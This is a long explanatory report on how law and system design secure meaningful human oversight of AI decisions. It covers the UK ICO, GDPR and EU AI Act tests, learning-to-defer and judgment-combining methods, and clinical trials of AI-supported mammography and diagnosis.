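The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports much the same problem among real employers. Most employers with automated recruitment tools believed that the software merely supported their managers, but managers with many applications to read were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats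 the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although she clicked the button, so the same procedure can produce human decisions for some applicants and automated decisions for others.

The rules are not yet settled. In November 2026, the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026). It is also preparing a statutory code, for which it collected evidence on AI agents until 20 November, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). Ministers have the power to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so they could rule out token review or approve it. The parallel rules for the police, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), contain the same power.

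Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, considered the current protection inadequate. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The committee held that human review requires more than having someone in the loop, as Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop*. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

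That is a demanding standard for a team whose AI gives advice, because advice is supposed to influence people. A workable reading is that the reviewer must be able to give her own reasons, whether or not she agrees with the AI. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee also wants prior approval for high-risk systems and a duty to tell people when an organisation uses AI on them. These recommendations are not law. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

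### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Its high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. This duty applies even if a person makes every final decision, in which case Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply.

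People assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results. For benefits software, this would include knowing which kinds of claim it handles badly. This duty is also the most likely to improve accuracy, since people in the bird experiment by Cabrera and colleagues benefited from the AI only when they had warnings about its errors.

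Under the Act, overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations to human decision-makers. A provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, but knowing about a bias doesn't stop a tired person from having it. The organisation using the system sets the overseer's workload, so the provider has little influence over it.

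The third duty is to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. A benefits official who sees "0.8" next to a claim needs to know whether it means that the claimant has an 80% chance of being ineligible or that the claim scored higher than 80% of others. If nobody told her, she could misread the output even if the system was accurate.

The overseer must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must be able to intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar. The wording doesn't protect her from a manager who dislikes delays. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that overriding an AI system also penalises the person who does it, since a model may respond badly to correction and leave her no choice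 but to start again. Stopping a system also requires a fallback, and the hospital that depended on its scan-reading program at night didn't have one.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a street against a database, the Act also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. To keep the checks separate, the second person should not see the first one's verdict, although the Act does not spell this out. EU or national law may waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate. This exception covers many of the authorities most likely to use such systems.

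The five general abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act requires the system to enable people to oversee it, not that they oversee it well. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Giving these people too little time would be hard to reconcile with that duty, but the Act sets no minimum time for oversight.

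These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet, though Article 22 of the GDPR does. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus amendments. Most companies now have until December 2027, as McClune notes. For AI built into products that already need safety certification, such as many medical devices, the date is August 2028. An organisation that buys a system now will probably still be using it when the duties take effect, so it makes sense to ask the supplier about them before signing the contract.

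### The standards for weapons

The AI Act excludes military systems. The main American standard for these is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the directive, the people who command and operate autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The United States said at UN talks in 2018 that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and its use. In its view, a commander can exercise judgment without manual control, by choosing when and where to deploy a weapon that then selects its own targets.

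The UN text goes somewhat further. An expert group in Geneva has been negotiating a draft, known as the rolling text, and the 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Adding "control" suggests that a good decision beforehand may not be enough. The draft linked this requirement to limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. But "context-appropriate" is as flexible as "appropriate", and neither phrase requires the positive human action in each attack that Article 36 wanted. The draft also remains non-binding, since the parties failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate for treaty talks.

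The American directive is stricter than the civilian rules in one respect, because it requires safeguards beyond a person's judgment. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the department must test them under realistic conditions. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further input from the operator. Article 22 relies much more on the individual reviewer.

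### Sixty refusals an hour

Suppose a benefits agency uses software that recommends refusing some claims. An official sees the claimant's name, the recommendation and a button to open the file. She signs 60 refusals an hour, or 420 in a seven-hour day. Suppose also that 4% of the recommended refusals, about 17 a day, are wrong, and that a proper check takes six minutes.

| Test | What it asks | The official's procedure |
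|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Does she draw strongly on the AI's output? | Yes, if she signs nearly every recommendation |
| Amsterdam appeal ruling | Can the agency show that she assessed the data, and did the claimant have a say? | No, if the log contains only her name and the time |
| ICO: authority and influence | May she change the result before it takes effect? | Yes, on paper |
| ICO: relevant data and factors | Did she consider what lay behind this refusal? | Hardly possible in one minute, unless the file is very short |
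| ICO: every decision | Did each claimant get such a review? | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can she interpret and override the output, with enough support? | Doubtful, even if the software has an override button |

On these facts, the refusals are very probably automated decisions. They are also significant, because refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The speed alone doesn't prove that they are automated, because no law sets a minimum time. If the agency refuses every claim that arrives after a fixed deadline, the software applies a rule that people have already made, and the ICO would not count this as a decision by the system. A person can check the date within a minute, but needs longer to judge whether a claimant is too ill to work.

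The official could try to compromise by studying five files for six minutes each and spending the other half hour on the remaining 55, at about 33 seconds a claim. Under the ICO's approach, only those five claimants would have a human decision.

To review every claim properly, the agency would need six officials instead of one, because each day's refusals would take 42 hours of work. It would also need to change the procedure. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, advises organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and adequate training, and to log each override with the reason for it. The agency should also record reasons for agreeing, since it will have to defend those decisions. The Amsterdam ruling is a good reason to invite the claimant to respond before the official decides.

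A British agency could instead accept that its software decides, and provide the four safeguards. Claimants would know that software had refused their claims, and those who objected would reach a person with time to read the file. That may serve them better than a signature that no one can tell apart from a real decision. But people who are ill or in debt often don't appeal, so some of the 17 wrong refusals would stand. A public agency in the EU would normally need a law that authorises the automated decisions and protects claimants, because it can rarely rely on consent or a contract.

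Six officials who satisfied every test might still not make the decisions more accurate. The tests cover whether a person had the knowledge, time and authority to decide. They don't measure whether the team makes fewer errors than the AI alone. If the officials reversed more correct refusals than wrong ones, the agency's decisions would be less accurate than its software's, even though the agency complied with the law.

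### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan School of Information, thinks rules of this kind do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. All of them rely on people being able to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Green argues from experiments and field studies that people mostly can't: they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably improve when given explanations.

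If Green is right, the rules do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The vendor can do the same, and when something goes wrong both can blame the official, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. The agency might never have introduced the system if it had been required to defend it without pointing to the official.

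Green's alternative is institutional oversight in two steps. First, before using an algorithm, an agency must justify why the decision is suitable for one and provide evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes. Second, the public reviews this justification, and the agency may go ahead only with democratic approval. In the benefits example, the agency would have to test officials on claims with known answers before it introduced the software. If officials reviewing 60 claims an hour missed most of the wrong refusals, the agency could not cite their review as a safeguard.

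Defenders of individual review can accept much of the evidence and still reject the conclusion by arguing that failures depend on working conditions. The problem for the official with 420 claims a day may be her caseload rather than human review itself. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, for instance by requiring them to justify their decisions and having several people decide together. The Dane County bail trial also shows that a person can do better than the formula advising her.

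Another answer is that reviewers do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles, such as giving reasons, taking responsibility, slowing a process down and treating the affected person with dignity. A claimant may be entitled to a hearing even if it rarely changes the result. This reply is strong when the reviewer meets or hears the claimant, but it doesn't justify involving an official who sees only a name and a button.

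Requiring proof before deployment also has limits. Software can become less accurate as its cases change, and a test on past claims may not include a claimant with unusual circumstances, whom someone will still have to deal with. Green's proposal is more convincing as a condition for relying on individual review than as a replacement for it.

Lawmakers have adopted only part of Green's proposal. The UK has not enacted the prior approval that the Joint Committee recommends, which would come close to Green's first step. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems for uses such as recruitment and benefits will assess their own compliance. Public bodies that deploy these systems will have to describe their human oversight in an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The Act does not require them to test beforehand whether their officials can catch the system's errors, or to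 obtain the public's approval.

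## Dividing the decisions between the person and the AI

A person who has to read 1,000 scans, or sign 420 refusals a day, cannot give each one much thought. An organisation can save her time by handing part of the work to the AI. The organisation can automate some stages of every decision, divide the cases between her and the AI, combine their separate answers with a formula, or split one decision into smaller tasks. Which decisions she can still change depends on the arrangement.

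### How much to automate at each stage

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a decision into four stages so that designers could choose a level of automation for each. They used a ten-level scale that builds on Sheridan and Verplank's. At level one the computer gives no help. At levels two to four it offers all the options, a few of them, or just one. At level five it waits for approval, and at level six it waits only a limited time before acting. From level seven it acts without waiting. At level seven it then informs the person, at level eight it informs her only if she asks, at level nine it informs her only if its program calls for it, and at level ten it leaves her out completely.

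Consider the decision whether to recall a woman after breast screening. Suppose the software processes 50 scans while an emergency keeps the radiologist away, and gets 44 right, the same rate as the clinic's AI in the earlier example.

| Setting | What the software does | What happens while she is away |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | Suggests recall or no recall | All 50 scans wait for her |
| Level 6 | Sends the result unless she vetoes it within an hour | If she is away longer than that, all 50 results go out, six of them wrong |
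| Level 8 | Sends the result and tells her only if she asks | All 50 results go out, and she may never hear of them |

Level four keeps the decision with the radiologist, but 50 women wait longer for an answer that was usually correct.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to judge a level of automation first by its effects on people, such as their workload, awareness and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the harm its errors could do. They thought designers could highly automate the gathering and analysis of information if the machine was reliable, but should highly automate the choice itself only for low-risk decisions. This is sensible advice for screening, but the scale measures only who acts, so an official who approves 60 refusals an hour without understanding any of them is still at level five.

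### Who takes which case

A fixed level treats all scans alike, even though the AI is more reliable on some than on others. A clinic can let the AI decide the scans it handles well and pass the rest to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of social media platforms, where software filters out obviously unacceptable posts and human moderators screen the others. Researchers call it *learning to defer* when the system learns from data which cases to pass on.

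The ideal rule is to pass a case on when:

Person's expected loss + cost of her time < AI's expected loss

The expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose the clinic sorts its 1,000 scans by the AI's confidence and finds these results:

| | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 scans on which the AI is least confident | 120 | 140 |
| The other 800 scans | 760 | 660 |
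| All 1,000 | 880 | 800 |

If each error counts as a loss of one, the expected loss per scan on the 200 uncertain scans is 0.40 for the AI and 0.30 for the person. The clinic earlier required one extra correct decision for every two hours of her time, so the two minutes she spends on a scan add about 0.017 to her expected loss. Her total of 0.317 is below 0.40, so the AI should pass these scans to her. On the other 800, the expected loss is 0.05 for the AI and 0.175 for her, even without counting her time, so the AI should keep them.

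This routing gives 760 + 140 = 900 correct decisions, 20 more than the AI alone and 100 more than the person alone. She works under seven hours instead of 33. By the net-gain formula of Ferrario and colleagues, the clinic gains about 17, whereas it lost about 12 when the person read every scan and the team scored 885.

The AI's confidence alone cannot show which scans to pass on, because scans that are hard for the AI may also be hard for the person. If she had been right on only 110 of the 200 uncertain scans, passing them on would have reduced the total to 870. An older approach, called rejection learning, does not account for this. It assigns every deferral the same penalty, and the AI passes on any case where its confidence falls below a set level. A clinic that wants to follow the ideal rule needs a model of the person's errors as well as the AI's.

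### How a system learns to defer

Mozannar and Sontag's method needs a set of past cases with the right answer and the person's own answer to each. They treat "defer" as one more answer the AI can give, alongside "cancer" and "no cancer". The AI assigns a probability to each of these three outputs, and training reduces this quantity, averaged over the cases:

Loss = −log *p*(right answer) − *m* × log *p*(defer)

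Here *m* is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if she got it wrong. The AI is therefore trained to give the right answer in every case, and also to defer in the cases she got right.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that, at the minimum, each answer's output equals its true probability divided by (1 + the person's chance of being right). The output for "defer" equals the person's chance of being right, divided by the same number. Suppose the AI can tell only that a scan has a 70% chance of being clear, and that the person is right on 90% of such scans. The outputs are then:

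- "no cancer": 0.7 / 1.9 = 0.37
- "cancer": 0.3 / 1.9 = 0.16
- "defer": 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.47

"Defer" is highest, so the scan goes to her. If she is right on only 60% of such scans, "no cancer" scores 0.44 and "defer" 0.38, so the AI classifies the scan itself, even though it is no more certain than before. This version counts all errors equally and ignores the time she spends, but the method can also include a penalty for asking her.

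A simpler method is to train the AI to be as accurate as possible, estimate the person's accuracy separately, and compare the two on each case. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the AI can only separate the classes with a straight line. If the AI trains alone, it fits neither group well because it has to use one line for both. If it learns when to defer while it learns to classify, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. As in the image experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI that is worse alone can make a better team. This advantage should shrink as models improve, because a more powerful AI has less need to specialise.

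Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on images, offensive language and chest X-rays, but they simulated the experts in the X-ray test. Real experts are harder to model because they tire, learn and leave. A radiologist who was right on 70% of the uncertain scans when they were mixed with others may also do better or worse when she sees only uncertain ones. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis does not cover missing expert answers, changes in an expert's behaviour or limits on her availability. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance changes. Until such methods are shown to work in practice, a clinic should periodically remeasure the radiologist's accuracy on the cases it sends her.

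### What routing does to control

Routing raises the clinic's score to 900, but nobody looks at the 40 errors among the 800 scans the AI keeps. The clinic could reduce these unseen errors by passing more scans to the person. Suppose that on the 200 kept scans where the AI is least confident, the AI is right on 180 and the person on 165.

| Scans the person reads | Correct decisions | Her hours | AI errors nobody sees |
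|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | 0 | 120 |
| 200 | 900 | 7 | 40 |
| 400 | 885 | 13 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 33 | 0 |

Passing the first 200 scans to the person improves both accuracy and control. After that, the two aims conflict. Passing on another 200 halves the number of unseen errors, but results in 15 fewer correct decisions and doubles her work. The clinic can't avoid this trade-off by choosing a better threshold, because she makes more errors than the AI on scans beyond the first 200.

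It could also leave the threshold alone and audit a random 5% of the 800 scans. That is 40 scans, or 80 minutes of reading, and would find about two of the 40 errors, with a one-in-eight chance of finding none. Two errors in 40 scans are consistent with a true error rate from under 1% to about 17%, so a single audit would hardly reveal that the AI's error rate had doubled. After ten such audits with 20 errors in total, the range narrows to about 3% to 8%. An audit of this size is useful for monitoring the AI over months but corrects very few individual decisions.

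The auditor also needs a better standard than her own opinion for checking the AI. The AI is right on 100 more of these 800 scans than she is. In a sample of 40, she would therefore object on average to at least five correct answers and catch at most two wrong ones. The clinic needs later test results, or a panel of readers, to tell which objections are sound.

Appeals restore human control in individual cases, but only if the people affected can tell that something is wrong. In cancer screening, a woman whom the AI recalls by mistake learns this at her next test, but a woman whose cancer is missed gets a letter saying her result is normal, so she has no reason to object. Appeals catch more of the errors that matter in benefits cases, because claimants at least know that the agency has refused them.

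An adjustable threshold gives people control over the rule. If audits show that the AI is overconfident on dense breast tissue, the clinic can send all such scans to a radiologist, however confident the AI is. Somebody must receive the audit results and have the authority to make that change. The AI still makes the 800 decisions, and under the ICO's approach they would still count as automated.

How many cases people must review also depends on how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and its confidence, and a review policy determined which answers went to a clinician. For each agent, the researchers chose the policy that reached a set reliability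 with the least clinician review, then tested it unchanged on other cases.

GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the questions and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases that comparing accuracy alone would have missed. The 76% target was low for medical work, and a higher one would probably require much more review. The approach also depends on reviewers being able to improve on the AI's answers, and routing has failed on some tasks where people judge another AI's output.

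### Combining two separate judgments

Routing uses only one judgment per case. The clinic could instead have the person and the AI both judge every scan and combine their answers with a statistical formula. If the formula ignores their confidence and always sides with the same one, the best it can score is 880, by using the AI's answer in all 220 disagreements. To do better, it has to take into account how sure each of them is.

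Suppose that half the scans in a set show cancer, that both state calibrated confidence, and that they make their errors independently. The odds of cancer are then:

Combined odds = person's odds × AI's odds

If the person is 60% sure of cancer, her odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If the AI is 90% sure that there is no cancer, its odds of cancer are 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. Multiplying the two gives 1.5 / 9 = 0.17, a 14% chance of cancer, so the combined decision follows the AI. If she is instead 95% sure, her odds are 19, the product is 2.1, and the chance of cancer is 68%. The decision then follows her judgment, even though the AI is more accurate on average.

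The example also shows why the formula needs calibrated confidence. If she says 95% but is right only 75% of the time when she says so, her real odds are 3, the product is 0.33, and the true chance of cancer is 25%. The formula would give 68%, so its answer would be wrong three times out of four.

The person and the AI must also make different errors. If each estimates an 80% chance of cancer for independent reasons, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. But if both estimates are based on the same shadow on the image, the chance stays at 80%.

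Steyvers and colleagues developed a Bayesian model in 2022 that estimates these things from past cases. It assumes that the person and the AI each have an underlying confidence in every possible answer, which tends to be higher for the right one. The model estimates how much higher, how noisy the confidence is, and how strongly the person's confidence correlates with the AI's. According to Steyvers and Kumar's summary of the findings, a person combined with an AI can outperform a pair of people or a pair of AI systems if the person and the AI are not too far apart in accuracy. The less correlated their predictions are, the larger this gap can be.

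Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, proposed a simpler formula:

Log-odds of the first option = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × person's signed confidence + *b*₂ × AI's signed confidence

Each party's confidence is positive if it chooses the first option and negative if it chooses the second. The weights *b*₁ and *b*₂ come from past cases and reflect how accurate and well calibrated each party is. They make the requirement for calibration less strict, because a smaller weight corrects for a party that is always overconfident to the same degree. But no weight can make confidence useful if it is unrelated to being right.

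The researchers tested the formula on 171 neuroscience experts and three versions of Llama 2, an openly available language model. The task was to pick out the abstract that reported a study's real results from an altered copy. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, and different items were difficult for the two groups. Adding a person improved all seven possible teams of one or more models. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately avoided the strongest models of the time, because a person can add little to a far superior AI. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than Llama 2, so the same experts would probably contribute much less today.

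When a formula decides, the person loses the final choice. The radiologist who was 60% sure of cancer could not stop the patient from getting an all-clear. If she had claimed to be 99% sure, the formula would have put the chance of cancer at 92% and the patient would have been called back for tests, so a radiologist who cares about control has a reason to exaggerate her confidence. If many radiologists did so, the accuracy gain would disappear. The radiologist also would probably not count as meaningfully involved under the ICO's criteria, because she can influence the outcome but has no authority to change it.

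Steyvers and Kumar conclude that an external formula is not workable where the person makes the final decision. The clinic could show the radiologist the combined estimate as advice, but then the result depends on how she uses it. It could also let the formula decide the clear cases and send those with a combined chance near 50% to a second radiologist. In every version, whoever sets the weights has a good deal of control. The simple formula lets a manager see how much the radiologist's view counts, which is seldom possible when people weigh advice in their heads.

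### Splitting one decision into subtasks

Giving a whole case to either the person or the AI can waste what the other knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with an AI that uses a patient's vital signs, working with a doctor who knows the patient's medical history. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a drug helps only patients who have exactly one of two traits, and that each trait occurs in half of patients, independently of the other. The AI has data only on the first trait, and the doctor knows only the second. Each is right half the time, and so is any rule that chooses between them. If the doctor tells the AI about the second trait, the AI can get every case right.

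In this arrangement the doctor supplies a fact and the AI makes the decision. The doctor controls only the input and can't reject a conclusion that ignores something the AI never asked about. The clinic could reverse the roles, so that the AI analyses the vital signs and the doctor decides using both that analysis and the fact she would have supplied. That keeps the final choice with a person but relies on her to combine the two correctly.

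In pooled experiments, teams that divided the work did better than other teams, but this is only a correlation. The Swedish MASAI trial offers stronger evidence because it randomly assigned over 100,000 women to either a procedure that divided the work or the usual one.

### How the MASAI trial divided the work

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues compared two ways of reading scans from women aged 40 to 80 screened at four sites in south-west Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, and the second knew the first one's verdict. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.

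- Scores of 1 to 9: one radiologist read the scan.
- A score of 10: two radiologists read it.
- Scores of 8 to 10: the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw only after a first look at the unmarked scan.
- The highest 1% of risk: the radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists saw the risk score for every scan and always made the final decision on recall. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two colleagues made a joint decision. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read a scan alone.

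Lång and colleagues deliberately invited automation bias by showing radiologists the score. They expected that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms if they knew a scan was low-risk and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high-risk. Designers more often try to suppress such influence. The approach depends on the score being accurate and on radiologists staying careful with low-scoring scans.

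### Results of the trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection and workload for the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

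| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

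Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44.2% fewer readings. The number of false alarms hardly changed. The 29% increase in detection was statistically significant, whereas the difference in the smaller interim sample had fallen just short of significance.

The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly showed that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse, but it did not show that it prevents interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), though these comparisons are only descriptive.

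The two groups were similar at the start, so they should have contained about the same number of cancers. But by the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 420 screening and interval cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest would be cancers that AI-supported reading found early and that would otherwise have appeared after the follow-up, or would never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers also raises the measured sensitivity, but it exposes women to treatment they don't need.

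Some details make widespread overdiagnosis less likely. Most of the extra cancers were invasive. About half of the extra in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, were high-grade, and the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also had no group in which the AI only sorted the scans, or only marked suspicious areas, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Mostly experienced radiologists at one reading centre read all the scans, and the trial used one make of machine and one version of the software, which is now several years old. Lång and colleagues planned to store the images so that researchers could test newer versions on them.

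Lång and colleagues found a saving in readings but did not measure reading time, so their result does not show how many working hours were saved. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* calculated that halving the readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload at Norwegian breast centres, because a reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds and radiologists there have many other duties.

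### Where the radiologists kept control

In the interim analysis, the program put 490 of nearly 40,000 scans in the highest-risk category. The radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 189 (38.6%), of whom 136 had cancer. They did not, then, just accept the program's output. Judging whether they were right about the other 301 would require knowing how many of those women later developed cancer.

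The radiologists had less control over how many of them read each scan. Only one radiologist read the 92% of scans that scored 9 or lower. The trial's designers set this threshold, and no radiologist chose the number of readers for an individual woman. A radiologist who was unsure could still ask for a joint meeting, but if she missed a cancer and had no doubts, no colleague would check the scan. On the automation scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the recall decision was at about level four, while the choice of one or two readers was almost fully automatic.

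Keeping a person on every scan took a lot of radiologists' time. Of the 244 cancers in the interim analysis, 208 were on scans with a score of 10, and 30 were on scans with a score of 8 or 9. The radiologists found the other six among the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. Skipping these scans would have saved about two-thirds of the AI group's readings and missed at most 2.5% of the cancers found.

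A trial in Córdoba, Spain, took that step with the same software. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (2026) compared an AI procedure with standard double reading on the same 31,301 women. In the AI procedure, no radiologist read the scans that the software classed as low-risk, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, exceeding the trial's preset limit. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The women in the trial had both procedures, whereas a hospital that adopted the AI procedure would no longer provide the standard double reading.

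The way a hospital divides the work can matter as much as the software. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled studies of several arrangements and found that triage consistently halved radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second reader with AI may only move work to the people who settle disagreements. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*, using AI as an extra check found more cancers but raised the workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. Compared with routine reading, one triage procedure simulated on the study's data reduced the workload by 44% and missed one cancer, while another reduced it by 37% and missed none.

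A hospital that lets software clear low-risk scans also needs another way to use the information radiologists get from outside the scan. In MASAI, 440 women were recalled after the program gave their scans a score of 1 to 9, and 114 of them were recalled because they had reported a symptom themselves, such as a lump. The program scored only the image. Someone therefore has to check whether a woman has reported a symptom before the software clears her scan, and send the scan to a radiologist if she has.

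## Presenting the AI's advice so that a person can judge it

A radiologist who makes the final decision on every scan still has to judge the software's advice. In the MASAI trial, for example, radiologists saw the program's marks only after a first look at the scan. Design choices like this affect how often people follow the advice and whether they follow it in the right cases.

### Physicians with an AI that scores higher than they do

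In one trial, physicians gained almost nothing from using an AI that did much better than they did. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US-licensed physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

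The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The researchers had refined the prompt that produced the 92%, whereas the physicians had no training in writing prompts and asked whatever they liked. Some physicians may never have seen an answer that good, so they did not necessarily ignore good advice. Goh and colleagues suggested training physicians to write prompts, or building tested prompts into hospital software. The 92% also comes from only 18 answers, three for each case.

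*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) kept the cases and the scoring but changed the procedure. Physicians pasted each whole case into a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up as a diagnostic partner. Of these physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using their usual sources, and then pasted in their answers with the case. The AI replied with its own analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's answers, which the physician then kept or revised.

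In Pakistan, a team led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi tested physicians who had all been trained to use AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that those with access to GPT-4o scored far higher than those without it. Because both groups had the training, the result shows the effect of access on trained physicians but doesn't measure the effect of the training.

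| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

In the later trials, physicians clearly did better with AI than without it, but in none of them did physicians with AI outscore the AI alone. Still, according to LUMS, Qazi's university, physicians outscored the AI in 31% of the cases. These cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed.

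The improvement since 2024 has several possible causes. Everett and colleagues made sure the AI received the full case, but their physicians were also more used to such tools. About 9% had never used generative AI, while 16% of those in the earlier trial had never used ChatGPT. The 75% baseline is the average score of the second group's first answers, so that group's gain includes any improvement that a second look at the case would have brought without AI.

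Physicians scored better on treatment decisions even with plain GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked on five cases with or without it. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

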